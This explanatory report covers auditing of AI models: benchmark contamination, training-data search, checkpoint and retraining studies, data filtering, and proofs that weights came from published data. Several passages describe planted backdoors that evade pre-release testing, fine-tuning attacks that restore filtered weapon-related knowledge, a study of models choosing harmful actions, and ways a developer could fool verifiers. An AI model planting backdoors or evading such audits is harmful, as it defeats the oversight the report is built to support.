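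Even strong evidence of contamination would not show how it happened. A developer may have added the questions deliberately, failed to filter them out, or collected a web page where someone had posted them. These causes have very different implications for the developer's honesty, but they can leave much the same traces in the weights.

### Where a behaviour came from

The same difficulty affects audits of bias. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found the model heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Anyone with the weights can repeat this measurement and look for the activations involved. But the cause could be Chinese web text that was censored before Moonshot collected it, the preferences of the people who rated the model's answers, or a decision to train the model to avoid certain subjects. If a developer also releases the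 base model, an auditor can at least check whether the bias was there before post-training. To narrow down the cause further, the auditor would need the post-training data or records of the developer's decisions. Casper and colleagues give the example of human raters who don't represent the wider population. If auditors know who the raters were, they know which social biases to test for.

It is easier to show from the weights that a model was trained on a particular personal or copyrighted text than to show that it wasn't. If a model recites three pages of a novel, its training data almost certainly included those pages in some form, though the auditor still can't determine whether the developer bought the book, copied it from a pirate site or collected the passage from a review. If the model recites nothing, the auditor learns very little, because models don't memorise most of what they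 are trained on. An author who suspects that a developer used their book may never get an answer from the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors may need the training data itself to assess whether a developer complied with copyright law.

Someone may also have planted a hidden behaviour in a model during training. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) notes that such behaviours can survive developers' pre-release testing. Access to the weights gives auditors more ways to look for hidden behaviours, but finding none doesn't prove that the model has none.

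### Deeper access for selected auditors

Developers of closed models can argue that public weights are less important than they seem. A company can give a few trusted auditors more than any open-weight release gives the public, including the training data and internal test results, and it can do so before releasing the model.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access, which combine access to the model with information about it. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model and receive basic information, such as which topics the developer excluded from the training data. At the highest, they can inspect activations, fine-tune the model in any way they like, read full internal test reports and run controlled searches of the datasets. By this measure, a typical open-weight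 release gives outsiders close to the highest level of access to the model, but close to the lowest level of information about it.

Companies could provide this without publishing anything. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let auditors run their own analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could also work on site in secure rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, or develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data and then submit them to be run on the real ones. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those in financial auditing, would further reduce the risk of leaks. But designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an unsolved problem. Some of the information auditors want, such as certain combinations of weights and activations, could let them reconstruct parts of the model.

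Some auditors already get access that the public doesn't. For its comparison with GLM-5.2, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites tests before release by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and pilots with the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research, as examples of deeper access. Public weights can't replace access before release, because the developer can no longer withdraw a model once outsiders can download it. An audit that finds a serious danger at that point is too late to prevent the release.

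In practice, selected access usually falls well short of what is possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to the internals, source code and training data of closed models as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Time is also short. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, and they report that external evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sometimes evaluators have to take the developer's word. For example, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is useful but less informative than seeing those results.

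Public weights also prevent a developer from choosing who audits its model. When access is by invitation, the developer can leave out critics, and a tester that hopes to be invited again may be reluctant to publish harsh conclusions. If two invited testers disagree, outsiders usually can't examine the same model to decide between them. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat an audit of public weights, so a poor audit is easier to expose.

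The argument for selected access is therefore strongest for decisions about whether to release a model and for questions that require confidential data. It is a weak argument against publishing weights, because a developer can offer both. Once a company has published its weights, it no longer has to worry about auditors leaking them. Z.ai could let a tester examine its next model before release and search the training data for benchmark questions, without publishing the data. The tester could then determine whether the training data was contaminated, which CAISI's scores can't show, although everyone else would have to trust the tester's account of the search.

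## What training data and code add to an audit

Auditors often can't tell from a model's weights whether it was trained on a particular text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* on a model with eight billion weights, after choosing at random which book passages, biographies and test questions went into its training data. Given one text that appeared once in the training data and another that never appeared, the best of several detection methods identified the one that had appeared only 55–58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Detection became almost perfect only for texts repeated 64 times or more.

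An auditor who has the training data can search it directly for a particular text. If the auditor also has the training code and checkpoints, they can investigate whether that text changed the model's behaviour.

### Searching the data

Reading terabytes of text for every query would take too long, so search tools for training data sort it in advance. They list every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that start there. This puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The list normally takes up several times as much storage as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) stores only a sample of the list, plus a compressed rearrangement of the text from which a program can work out the rest. This reduces the index to 44% of the size of the text. The team indexed 46 terabytes,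 mostly web pages, in 50 days on one machine, and anyone can search the result online.

Xu and colleagues searched training data for test questions by cutting each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and counting how many appeared in the data. They classed a question as "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared. In DCLM-baseline, a public dataset that Wei and colleagues also used, 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, were dirty, as were 40.1% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test. Most of the dirty entries appeared with the correct answer.

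The search also identifies the web page that contained a question, which can't be determined from the weights. Some questions had reached the web through online quizzes or papers that quoted them as examples. The test's creators had taken others from the web. None of this suggests that a developer cheated.

Searching the training data would help the auditor whose model scored 90% on 200 public questions and 70% on fresh ones. Suppose the auditor finds 133 of the public questions there. If the model answered all 133 correctly but only 47 of the other 67 (70%), memorisation is a good explanation for the gap. If it got about 90% of both groups right, the auditor should look for another cause. The comparison isn't conclusive, because questions that circulate on the web may also be easier.

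These searches find only exact wording, so they would have missed the reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data. They work better for personal data such as an email address, which usually appears in only a few forms.

Auditors can also use the training data to write better prompts. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), written by the developers of a multilingual model, tested the model on 965 documents from the last part of its training data. It gave the model up to half of each document and compared the model's continuation with the original. On average the two were quite different, but the model nearly copied a few documents, mostly translations and program code. An auditor with only the weights would have had to guess which documents to try.

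### Matching answers to training text

OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, starts from a model's answer and looks for the same words in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The program finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, and drops any stretch that is part of a longer match.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or unusual. For an answer of 460 tokens, it keeps 23.
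3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the user's question and the model's answer.

For the largest Olmo 2 model, this covers 3.2 billion documents from all stages of training, and the search takes about 4.5 seconds.

In one example, Olmo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one line of Olmo's calculation word for word in the post-training data. The model may have memorised that line. But the line only calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is a standard exercise, so the match reveals little about how the model solved the rest of the problem.

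Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a document and a model's answer doesn't show that the document caused the answer. If a sentence appears in thousands of documents, removing the ten that OLMoTrace displays would probably not change the answer. A document can also influence a model without sharing any wording with its answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens but fell far behind a competing method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match. Auditors should therefore treat OLMoTrace's results as leads.

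### Following a behaviour across checkpoints

Suppose a model repeats a false claim about a vaccine. An auditor with the model's training checkpoints can ask each one the same question and find where the claim first becomes likely. If the developer has also published the order of the training data, the auditor can search the text the model processed between that checkpoint and the previous one.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) used Olmo's checkpoints to study how models learn facts. The researchers wrote passages about invented people and events, such as a government of Mars, so that the model could not already have learned the facts. They then resumed training from checkpoints saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, adding the passages to the original data. Some passages appeared once,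 some ten times in the same words, and others in ten different wordings. After each training step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct endings of 1,800 test sentences.

The probability jumped after each exposure and then declined. The share of the gain that remained, *R*, fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of steps since its peak:

Δ*R* ≈ −*a* log(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

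The model therefore lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. At the middle checkpoint, it forgot exact sentences at a rate, *a*, of 0.25 after identical repetitions and 0.21 after paraphrases. The model with seven billion weights gained more from each exposure than the one with one billion, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model never learns some rare facts because it forgets each exposure before the next.

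These results make the source of the vaccine claim harder to find. If a model learns by accumulating small gains, the text it trained on just before it began making the claim may be only the last of many contributions. The auditor would need to search the earlier data too.

Checkpoints can also reveal what a finished model has forgotten. Wei and colleagues trained six models with one billion weights each, inserting the same texts at different times. The final model had not memorised the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. So a developer may have used a book early in training even if the final model doesn't reproduce it.

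Chang and colleagues say they chose Olmo because Ai2 had published the model's checkpoints, the order of its training data and the saved state of the training program. The Open Source Initiative's definition makes checkpoints optional, so a developer could meet it without making such a study possible.

### Retraining with one change

Researchers can establish that some part of the data caused a behaviour by training two models on data that differs only in that part. Comparing finished models is less reliable. A model that has memorised a sentence, for example, may have done so because the sentence is simple or because it appeared many times in the data.

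Wei and colleagues separated these explanations by randomly assigning how many times each inserted text appeared: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. Their eight main models covered every combination of two sizes (one and eight billion weights), two amounts of data (100 and 500 billion tokens), and training with or without the insertions. They first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted texts so the counts would be accurate.

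The models trained on more data generally memorised less from the same number of copies, and the larger models memorised more than the smaller ones. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of the details could get the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens to identify a missing detail with almost 100% accuracy. Attackers who knew only the person's name did much worse.

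The effect of test questions in the data also depends on how often they appear. For *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained an Olmo 2 model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. The model scored about one percentage point higher on test questions that appeared four times in the data and 19 points higher on those that appeared 144 times. In Wei and colleagues' models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised scores on three tests. An auditor who finds a few copies of a question in trillions of tokens should therefore expect any effect to be small but can't assume there is none.

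Researchers can change the training code instead. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained on the same data, some with the text in its normal order and others with gaps to fill. Any difference in what the models memorise should then come from the training format.

Retraining can also help find the source of a harmful tendency. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI behaving badly. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on ordinary data, one on data from which they had filtered most discussion of AI, and two on ordinary data plus about 1% of artificial documents showing AI systems behaving well or badly. The researchers then described situations such as an AI designing its successor, and had each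 model choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one. These were the results before post-training:

| Version | Harmful choices, on questions related to the added documents | Harmful choices, on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first version still made harmful choices 34% of the time, and the last version did so 9% of the time.

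The benefit of good examples is clear, but the evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is weaker. Adding bad examples had no effect on the second set of questions, and after post-training, the model trained with them made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary data. The filter also removed neutral text about AI, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the removed material mattered.

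### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Che and colleagues showed that knowledge removed from a finished model is often easy to restore. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning the knowledge in the first place. They had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological weapons, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The filter flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

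O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without the flagged documents. In one version, a second program rechecked the flagged documents for the final stage of training and let about half back in. The researchers then tested all the models on questions about relatively harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare a list of possible answers, and they showed no measurable loss of general ability.

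The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, over ten times more than models protected by earlier methods applied after training could resist. Those methods could fail even when someone fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A method applied after training helped with this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with passages supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also note that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips.

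Some researchers suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Tice and colleagues' results only partly support this. Filtering reduced harmful choices in their experiment, but adding good examples worked much better.

O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers say they filter their pretraining data but don't explain exactly what they remove or how they check the results. An auditor with the data can run a separate filter over it to see what the developer missed, while one with only the weights can test the developer's claim indirectly, through fine-tuning.

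### Size, cost and scale

Modern training datasets are too large for anyone to read. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 26,000 years to finish Olmo 2's. Auditors therefore have to know roughly what they are looking for, or rely on programs that make mistakes. Even a perfect search would not be enough, because data that looks harmless can still have harmful effects. These methods also assume that the developer used the data it published. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) argues that fully open releases such as Olmo don't prove this.

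Retraining is expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. At $2 an hour, training two versions to compare them would cost $80,000, more than most auditors can afford. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so training one of these models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations, which is fewer than the largest models use, would need about 440 times as much computing. At the same price and efficiency, the comparison would cost about $35 million.

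Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the computation needed by running ten experiments in one training run. Together, the experiments changed only 1.8% of the data and reproduced the findings of five earlier studies. The researchers also did not need to train an unmodified model for comparison, because Ai2 had already published one. Their approach depends on the experiments not affecting one another. They found little interference, but it would be harder to rule out if one experiment removed 8% of all documents, as O'Brien and colleagues' filter did.

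Starting from a checkpoint also takes less compute than training from scratch. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding them only in the last tenth of training. But Wei and colleagues found that models retain material from late in training better, so an auditor who inserts a text near the end may overestimate the effect it had when the developer used it earlier.

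How far any of these results apply to leading models is unclear. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 350 times as many weights as the largest model in the retraining studies above. Larger models memorise more, but developers also train them on more data, which weakens the effect of each document. The net result is hard to predict. The evidence on filtering is better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. They used medicine as a substitute for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities.

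Researchers also have to work with the models that are available. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) still uses the small Pythia models from 2023, whose checkpoints, data and training code are public.

### Alternatives to publishing everything

A developer that can't or won't publish its training data can instead publish a summary, as the EU now requires of many developers, host a search index that the public can query, or let chosen auditors examine the data under supervision. Liu and colleagues point out that any company with its model's full training data could run OLMoTrace, so a closed model could have a public index too.

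| Audit question | Full release | Searchable index | Supervised access | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this test question, name or passage in the data? | Yes | Yes, if the wording matches | Yes | Rarely |
| Where did the developer get it? | Usually | Yes, if the index shows sources | Usually | Only in general terms |
| How much harmful material of a certain kind is there? | Yes, with a good classifier | Only for known phrases | Yes, with a good classifier | Only if the developer reports it |
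| Did this material cause a behaviour? | Yes, with the training code and enough computing power | No | Yes, if the developer allows retraining | No |
| Can other people check the answer? | Yes | They can repeat the search but can't confirm that the index is complete | Only if the developer admits them | No |

A summary still helps an auditor decide what to ask next. If it lists medical forums among the sources, for example, the auditor has a reason to ask how the developer removed patients' names.

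An index can still expose the text it covers. Xu and colleagues' index files contain the whole dataset in compressed form, so to keep the text private, a developer would have to keep the files on its own server and answer queries there. Even an index that returned only counts could leak personal information. Someone could search for "Her phone number is" followed by each possible digit, keep any that matched, and repeat until they had the full number. The developer would need to limit queries or block some kinds of search.

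Privacy is the strongest objection to full release, because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Someone who uses their right under EU law to have personal data erased may be removed from the next version of a dataset but remain in earlier ones. Much of the text was already on the web, but a searchable collection makes it easier to gather scattered facts about a person. It also helps that person find out what the developer collected.

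Copyright is a better argument for an index or supervised access than for secrecy, since authors have an interest in knowing whether a developer used their work. Wei and colleagues suggest that courts could judge training partly by how much a model memorises. The result depends on how memorisation is measured, so two expert witnesses could honestly disagree about the same model. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage had a statistically detectable effect on one of their models, but a test of word-for-word reproduction detected nothing until there were 16 copies.

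Dangerous material needs different treatment because collecting it in one place adds to the danger. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would have more trouble finding good fine-tuning data than computing power. The biology documents and tests they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make, and people have to apply for access to the documents. They also withheld the documents their own filter had removed. This probably has a limited effect, since the filtering code and original dataset are public and a capable attacker could repeat much of the work. Withholding would protect more if a developer's original data were private. An auditor would still need to see the removed documents to check whether the filter had also taken out ordinary medical material, and supervised access would allow that without making the collection public.

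## How to verify that a model came from its published data and code

An auditor can learn about a model by searching a dataset only if the developer trained the model on it. Disclosing data and code does not prove that they produced the released weights, and very few open releases allow anyone to verify that they did.

Some gaps in disclosure are easy to see. In December 2026 the OpenEuroLLM consortium released Prelude 9B with its weights, checkpoints, code and training logs, but it was still preparing the data from the final phase of training, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). Researchers therefore know which phase they can't examine. A false disclosure looks complete. If a laboratory trains a model on a public dataset plus 500 pages of a pirated textbook but publishes only the public dataset, everything it released still downloads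 and runs. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a larger deception, in which a developer trains first on privately scraped text and then on an approved collection, but declares only the approved collection.

The mismatch can also be innocent. An engineer may upload the wrong version of a dataset, or remove personal details from it after training. An auditor who searches that dataset will get misleading answers either way.

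### Why rerunning the recipe doesn't settle it

The obvious check is to train the model again from the published materials and compare the results, but this is too expensive to do often. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, calculate that a government that did it for every audit would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adds that many developers would refuse to hand over their data and weights. Even with a fully open model and unlimited money, the auditor would usually get different weights, because rounding errors differ between training runs.

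Most numbers in a model are in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and *a* = 100, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.4.

- (*a* + *b*) + *c*: 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again.
- *a* + (*b* + *c*): 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real computers work in binary and often keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

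During training, the program adds up contributions from many examples to decide how far to move each weight. Suppose the contributions to one weight are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and each addition is rounded to three significant digits. A processor that adds them in order gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. A graphics chip might split the work, adding 100 and 0.4 to get 100 in one group of circuits and 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8 in another. Combining the two results gives 101. If the program moves the weight by a thousandth of the total, one machine moves it by 0.100 and the other by 0.101. The next step then starts from different weights, so the same examples produce different contributions, and the two runs drift apart over thousands of steps. Real chips split a sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips split it differently.

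An auditor whose rerun produces different weights therefore can't tell whether the developer lied or the chips rounded differently. Comparing benchmark scores doesn't help much, because a model trained without the 500 textbook pages would probably score about the same.

Training software often has a "deterministic" mode, which makes a calculation give the same result each time it runs on the same machine with the same set-up. Bit-for-bit reproducibility is stronger because the result must also be identical on different machines. Gensyn, a company that develops tools for checking AI computations, warns in its documentation that two NVIDIA chips, the A100 and the H100, still give different outputs in the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used software library. Determinism is enough for a developer repeating its own work, but an auditor rarely has the developer's machines. An early attempt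 to solve this problem, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved exact replication across three types of NVIDIA chip for models with up to 117 million weights.

### Checks that allow for rounding

Other researchers accepted that repeated training would give slightly different weights and asked how much difference to allow. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed *Proof-of-Learning* to help a developer prove that it had trained a model that someone else had stolen. Their method requires the developer to log its settings, a checkpoint every *k* steps, which examples it used at each step, and hashes of those examples, which are short codes that change if the data changes.

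A verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random. The verifier then loads a checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps and compares the result, *W*′, with the developer's next checkpoint, *W*:

distance(*W*′, *W*) ≤ *δ*

The tolerance, *δ*, allows for rounding and other hardware noise. To save computing power, the verifier repeats only the stretches of training where the weights changed most, because a faked log is likely to contain large jumps.

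This method can expose a thief who has the final weights and invents a history for them, but a careful cheat could exploit the tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different checkpoints may fall within the tolerance, so a match shows only that the log is plausible. Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included most of the method's inventors, later concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that nobody could make the method provably robust without a better understanding of how training works.

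Proof-of-learning is also designed against thieves who want to spend less than honest training would cost. A developer hiding some of its data has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more to keep that data hidden. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which should defeat any computationally feasible deception. They describe their own methods as a first step towards it. The developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, and must derive its random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in the dataset changes both, so the developer can't easily design a false dataset later to fit the weights it already has.

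The verifier then looks for signs that the model learned from each part of the data at the claimed time. A model tends to fit a passage best just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the passage

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. The result should jump at the first checkpoint after the model has processed the passage. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the passage or invented the checkpoint. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the cost of training, and the verifier can repeat any stretch that looks suspicious.

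In experiments, mostly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, these checks exposed logs stitched together from two training runs, invented checkpoints, and claims to have used data that the developer had skipped. Undeclared additions are harder to find, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of a text they don't know about. When the researchers secretly added 5% of program code to one stretch of training, the weights moved further than usual, and repeating that stretch confirmed the deception. But each stretch covered about 490 million tokens, so the addition was as long as a few hundred novels. The textbook would be about a hundredth of that length. A developer could also hide an addition by leaving out an equal amount of declared text, so that the weights moved a normal distance.

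Detection also depends on luck, because the main run had 18 such stretches and a verifier who repeated three at random would have a one-in-six chance of picking the one with the textbook. Even then, the difference might fall within the tolerance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. The method is better suited to a regulator who suspects that a developer used a large forbidden dataset.

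Proof-of-learning lets a developer verify a model's origin without making its training data public. The developer can publish hashes of the data and show the data itself to a verifier later. A hospital could use this to convince a regulator that its model came from a particular set of patient records without releasing them to the public. The regulator would still need to repeat the training in secure facilities.

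### Exact replay in OPEN-1B

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn tried to eliminate the rounding differences so that a verifier needs no tolerance. In September 2026 they released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100 chips. Along with the weights, they released the pretraining data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Each hash covers the weights and the rest of the training program's state, so a replay that differs by a single bit will not match.

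Different machines had to agree on every calculation, which meant removing several sources of variation:

| Why two machines would differ | What OPEN-1B does |
|---|---|
| They add the same numbers in different orders | Fixes one order for all machines |
| When multiplying and then adding, some round once and others round twice | Rounds twice everywhere |
| Some replace extremely small numbers with zero | Replaces them with zero everywhere |
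| Their random-number generators produce different sequences from the same seed | Calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence |
| A different number of chips changes which examples go into each step | Makes the order of the data depend only on the seed and the list of data files |

The second row can matter more than it seems. On the three-digit computer, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 comes to 0 if the machine rounds after multiplying, but 0.0029 if it rounds only at the end.

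The last row lets an auditor replay a cluster's work on one computer. The training program joins the documents into a single stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,096 tokens. Each step uses a particular range of windows, divided among the 48 chips. An auditor with one chip can process each chip's share in turn. The auditor's program then adds the contributions in the order the cluster used, updates the weights and compares the hash. This works on ordinary NVIDIA graphics cards, Apple computers and standard processors.

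A typical step took 28 seconds on the cluster. A single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a step and nearly two and a half years for the whole run, based on the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one eight-chip machine. They therefore propose that many auditors each replay a few steps. A thousand people with an H100 each could cover the run in about a day, but H100s are expensive, and most volunteers would have much slower machines.

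Each replay checks only that one state of the model led to the next, so a complete proof requires checking every step from the random starting weights to the final ones. The 500 textbook pages would come to perhaps 250,000 tokens, and a typical step processes 4.7 million, so a dishonest developer could hide them all in one step. If auditors checked a random 10% of the steps, they would have a 10% chance of finding that step. If the developer had tampered with 20 steps, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 88%.

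It is unclear how much of the run anyone outside Gensyn has checked, since Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps outsiders have replayed. The training stopped and restarted several times, and after each restart Gensyn's own team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from before. When Donaghy and colleagues call the run "fully auditable", they mean that people could audit all of it, not that someone has.

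Auditors also have to trust some of the developer's software. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps, the library that performs the reproducible arithmetic, as proprietary. If it contained a fault, accidental or deliberate, the original run and the replay could contain the same error and still match. Another group could reduce this risk by writing its own library to the same rules and checking that it produced the same hashes. Donaghy and colleagues call the model open source, but its use of a proprietary library may conflict with the OSAID, which requires complete training code under an approved licence.

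Software updates also make verification harder. Gensyn has a related tool that issues "receipts" for a model's answers so that others can confirm them by rerunning the model. According to its documentation, a later version changed the exact output of one operation, so some older receipts may no longer pass. For OPEN-1B to remain auditable in ten years, someone will have to preserve the right version of the software as well as the data.

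Gensyn has a commercial interest in the argument that only exact replay is good enough. It developed RepOps for a market in computing power, where buyers need to check work done by suppliers they don't trust. In December 2025 it offered 300 million digital tokens for sale and promoted "deterministic verification" as part of the network behind them, according to AAP's *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar*. Its criticism of the earlier methods is still fair, since Choi and colleagues concede the main weakness. The approach has also had some academic recognition. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), a poster by researchers from Gensyn and New York University, won a prize at a leading computer-security conference.

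### The cost in speed and scale

Forcing chips to work in a fixed order makes them much slower. Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with a standard PyTorch version of the same model, on one machine and on six, each with eight chips:

| Software | Tokens per second, one machine | Tokens per second, six machines |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch, 16-bit numbers | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit numbers | 23,600 | 129,100 |
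| Reproducible, 8-bit numbers | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit numbers, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

The reported slowdown from reproducible training, about five times relative to PyTorch, was measured on six machines without hashing. The released run included hashing, and at that setting training was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The gap might be wider on a better cluster, because the slow connections between these machines slowed PyTorch more than the reproducible software.

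The team used 8-bit numbers to recover some speed, but the model predicted text somewhat less well than a 16-bit version trained with the same recipe. The team also trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size from Ai2, partly because training was so slow. On a common set of tests, OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 and OLMo 2 1B averaged 31.9.

The overhead would be greater on larger clusters. Adding up contributions from different machines in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's usual method on two machines and 3.5 times as long on six. Part of that increase comes from using six machines, because the method combines machines in pairs and works best with two, four or eight. The team also expects to remove most of the hashing overhead by moving hashing onto the graphics chips. But the largest cluster they report has six machines, and leading developers use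 thousands.

Disclosure now extends to much larger training runs. In October 2026 the Marin project released Snowball, a model with 67 billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens, 25 times as many tokens as OPEN-1B. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) states that all the information needed to reproduce Snowball is public. But Donaghy and colleagues count an earlier Marin model among those whose training nobody can fully verify.

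OPEN-1B is also only a base model, so its proof doesn't cover any post-training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model writes answers during training and learns from their scores, so much of the data doesn't exist beforehand. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their method for this reason. Exact replay should work in principle, because an auditor could regenerate the same answers, but Donaghy and colleagues have not demonstrated this.

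### What a verified origin leaves open

Even a complete audit of OPEN-1B would establish only where its weights came from. If someone had planted a backdoor in the published data, every step would still match, so auditors would also have to search the data and test the model's behaviour. Donaghy and colleagues overstate their method when they write that it makes an auditor "absolutely certain which biases may be present". The auditor can be certain what data the model was trained on, but nobody can reliably predict from 400 billion tokens what biases it will acquire. Ortega, Decker and Boneville are more careful about Gensyn's receipts, which they say can't show whether the underlying model is correct.

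A proof of origin also doesn't show how the developer chose the data. OPEN-1B's team combined four public collections and did little further filtering. Two-thirds of the mixture came from DCLM-Baseline, whose creators had already filtered web pages for quality, and the audit doesn't cover that earlier filtering. Xu and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for a sample of MMLU questions and found more than a quarter of them. Exact replay would confirm that OPEN-1B was trained on this contaminated dataset, although the model scored 25.9% on MMLU, about what guessing would give.

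The audit covers only the run that the developer chose to release. A company could train ten models with different seeds and publish the one with the best test scores, and every step of that run would pass the audit. Donaghy and colleagues mention an earlier run of their own, in which a fault appeared after about 116 billion tokens and led them to change the design. Outsiders know about this fault because the team described it. Replaying the released model's training would not have revealed it.

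Exact verification may also conflict with people's right to have their data deleted. If Gensyn had to remove one document from the published dataset, auditors could no longer replay the step that used it. If they rebuilt the stream without that document, the text after it would move forward, and the later steps would stop matching too. Choi and colleagues' looser checks would still pass if a few documents were missing, for the same reason they can miss a few additions.

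## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

Researchers who study a model depend mostly on what its developer chooses to publish. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers that offer models in Europe to disclose some information, even if they are based elsewhere. It exempts many open-source developers from part of this requirement, so the legal meaning of "open source" affects how much a regulator will learn about a model.

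### Systems and models

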